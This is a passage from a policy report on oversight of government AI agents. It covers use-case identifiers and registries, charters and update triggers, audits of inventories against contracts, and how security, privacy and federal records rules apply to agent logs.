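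Except for classified information, the bill would have required an agency to get OMB's advance approval before withholding a whole charter and to notify Congress and its own inspector general. That is a stronger check than the current system, but it would be slow if agencies needed a waiver for every sensitive agent.

### Identifiers and updates

The easiest reform would be to publish the identifiers that agencies are already supposed to assign. Brookings recommends that OMB include a consistent identifier for each use in its consolidated file, so that readers can follow the use from year to year.

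A use-case identifier refers to a job, and one agent may do several jobs. It also doesn't help an employer check whether an email from an agent is genuine. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) examines identifiers that would show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Watermarks can mark text, images or audio as AI-made, but these identifiers would also cover an agent's use of other software.

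In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with identifiers. They consider identifiers most warranted when AI makes financial transactions or contacts people, and the benefits agent does both. If its emails carried an identifier, an employer could look the agent up in the inventory before sending someone's pay records. A payment service could limit how often agents without identifiers use it, rather than exclude them.

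A plain code in an email would be easy to copy, so identifiers need cryptographic protection against forgery. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves other questions open, including when an identifier should reveal the user's identity, whether there should be a registry, and how to stop attackers from using identifiers to target particular agents.

Outside government, *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype of such a registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific research. It gives each system a permanent code and a public profile, which should include the underlying model and its version, the responsible human operator and the system's published work. The prototype shows that a basic registry needs only simple web software, but it doesn't show that operators will keep their profiles current. The minimum profile also has no field for permissions.

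An identifier is more useful if the entry behind it is up to date. The bill would have required agencies to publish a charter before using a system and, according to the committee's explanation, to issue a new one within 30 days of any major change. (The bill's text reads "not less than 30 days after", apparently a drafting error.) For agents, the most important trigger for an update would be a new permission to change, spend or send something. A rule that required updates only for new versions of the model would create more paperwork and could fail to cover a chatbot's new power to close claims.

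### A reason for every refusal of the label

Agencies must publicly explain why they rebutted the presumption that a use is high-impact, but they don't have to explain why they never applied that presumption to a use. FedScoop found in April 2026 that the General Services Administration's inventory did not sort its AI uses by risk level.

OMB could require a written reason for omitting the high-impact label whenever a use involves a purpose on the memo's high-impact list or an agent acts without approval. Requiring one for all 3,166 entries without the label would waste time on tools such as meeting transcribers.

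The reason would have to be specific, such as "A caseworker reads the pay records before closing any file." An auditor can check that claim against staffing levels and logs. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies simply cited the principal-basis test when they determined that a use was not high-impact, but saying "The AI is not a principal basis" only restates the rule.

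The explanations published so far have been useful, even when brief. Brookings used them to work out why many uses had lost their labels, and an outside analyst challenged HHS's reasoning about its tool for separated children. But there is no clear evidence that a published reason has made an agency restore a label.

### Checking inventories against contracts

All these reforms rely on agencies to report their own AI. An auditor could instead start with contracts and security authorizations, then look for the matching inventory entries.

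GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) comes close to such a check, though its subject was how agencies buy AI. GAO started mostly from inventories and news reports, asked officials which uses had contracts, and reviewed 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 acquisitions. In one case, agency leaders suggested a recent use that was not in the public inventory. The use may have been too new to list, so its absence doesn't prove that the agency broke a rule. For the Defense Department, GAO worked from a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities, so auditors can examine some military AI that the public can't.

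Contracts would not reveal every use of AI. GAO found that vendors sometimes introduced AI that an agency had not asked for, so the original contract might not mention it. An agent that an employee builds with an existing tool may have no contract of its own.

The bill would have dealt with part of this problem by requiring contractors to supply the information agencies need for their charters. Inspectors general would also have checked every two years whether charters existed, reflected significant changes and used the exemptions properly. These checks would be one of the more expensive reforms because they require skilled auditors at every agency.

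Outside checks also have the best record of finding what agencies missed, as GAO's audit of the IRS and the Ontario auditors' review of network logs showed. An inspector general could check a sample of contracts and logs each year for much less than a full audit would cost.

### Do other duties already reach agents?

An agent missing from the inventory may still be subject to other federal rules. Three are especially relevant, and none depends on whether the agent is high-impact.

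Security authorization applies to information systems whether or not they use AI. Reviewers consider what a system connects to and who has access, so their files may already contain much of the information a permissions-based form would collect. But Brookings describes authorization as a security assessment at one point in time, and says major changes typically trigger another. If an agency has authorized a platform for building agents, a new agent built on it might not count as a major change.

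Privacy assessments should cover the benefits agent but may not cover a coding agent that handles no personal data. In GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), experts warned that AI may reveal sensitive information in raw data. According to Brookings, GAO recommended that OMB identify the known privacy risks agencies should address in their AI policies.

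Records law may apply more broadly, because it also covers the Defense Department. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on August 21, 2026, advises that using AI does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt, output or log is a record depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, shared it or put it into an official system.

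The National Archives' guidance fits chatbots better than agents. It lists five common uses of AI: answering questions, summarizing documents, drafting, transcribing or summarizing meetings, and revising text. In each, a person gives an instruction and gets a result back. The National Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

For the benefits agent, the guidance might apply as follows:

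| Material | Federal record? |
|---|---|
| Closure notice sent to a claimant | Yes, because the agency uses it for official business |
| Draft that a caseworker turns into a final decision | Possibly, but the agency may be able to destroy it once the final version exists |
| Log of the agent's searches and requests | Uncertain |
| Code written specially for the agent | Probably |
| The unmodified commercial model | No |

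The log matters most if a claimant believes that the agent never asked her former employer for the pay records that would prove her case. Under the guidance, keeping an audit trail does not by itself make it a record, but using it in an investigation does. Information that stays on a vendor's platform may not count as received by the agency. The agency could therefore have her closure notice but not the log that would settle the dispute. It could also reasonably decide to keep the log, because records policies must protect the rights of people affected by its work.

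Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight if they don't create records of their interactions with AI. But keeping every prompt would be a huge task. An official cited by Will (2026) in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* said that more than 3.4 million people across government were using AI through discounted federal deals in May 2026.

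A narrower rule would require agencies to keep logs whenever an agent changes, spends or sends something on the government's behalf. Chan and colleagues also assess activity logs as a way to oversee agents, and note that such measures raise concerns about privacy and concentration of power. Logs of the benefits agent would contain medical and pay records, so the agency would need to limit who could read them and how long they were kept.

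### Would more fields just mean more blanks?

OMB objects that separate entries for every off-the-shelf product are impracticable. That is surely right for chatbots that millions of employees use to polish emails, but it is less convincing for a commercial agent that can publish posts, install code or pay bills. OMB could keep consolidated reporting for tools that only make suggestions and require separate entries for agents with significant permissions, perhaps exempting small purchases such as hotel bookings.

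Agencies already leave many of the current risk fields blank, which is the best evidence that a longer form could produce more blanks. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI laws and orders. Langevin warns that agencies with less money and technical skill may struggle to apply the current safeguards. For example, the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., was still developing procedures for its AI governance body.

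Chief AI officers often have little time for this work. Stanford HAI found that 89% of publicly named chief AI officers also held another major role, such as chief information officer. An overworked official might copy the same answer into every entry. The Center for Democracy & Technology described the first year under M-25-21 as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice".

In addition to better forms, Sanders and Schneier want impact assessments and public comment processes for government AI. They suggest that Canada's system could require agencies to respond to comments before starting a sensitive use. This requirement could expose problems that officials overlooked, but it would delay useful tools as well as harmful ones. It therefore makes more sense for an agent that closes benefit claims than for one that books meeting rooms.

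Agencies could avoid some box-ticking by filling in the permission fields automatically from the software that controls access to their systems. The entry would then change when an administrator gave the agent a new permission, even if nobody remembered to update the inventory. Officials would still have to describe how the agent affects people, and an auditor would have to check that the access software covered every agent.
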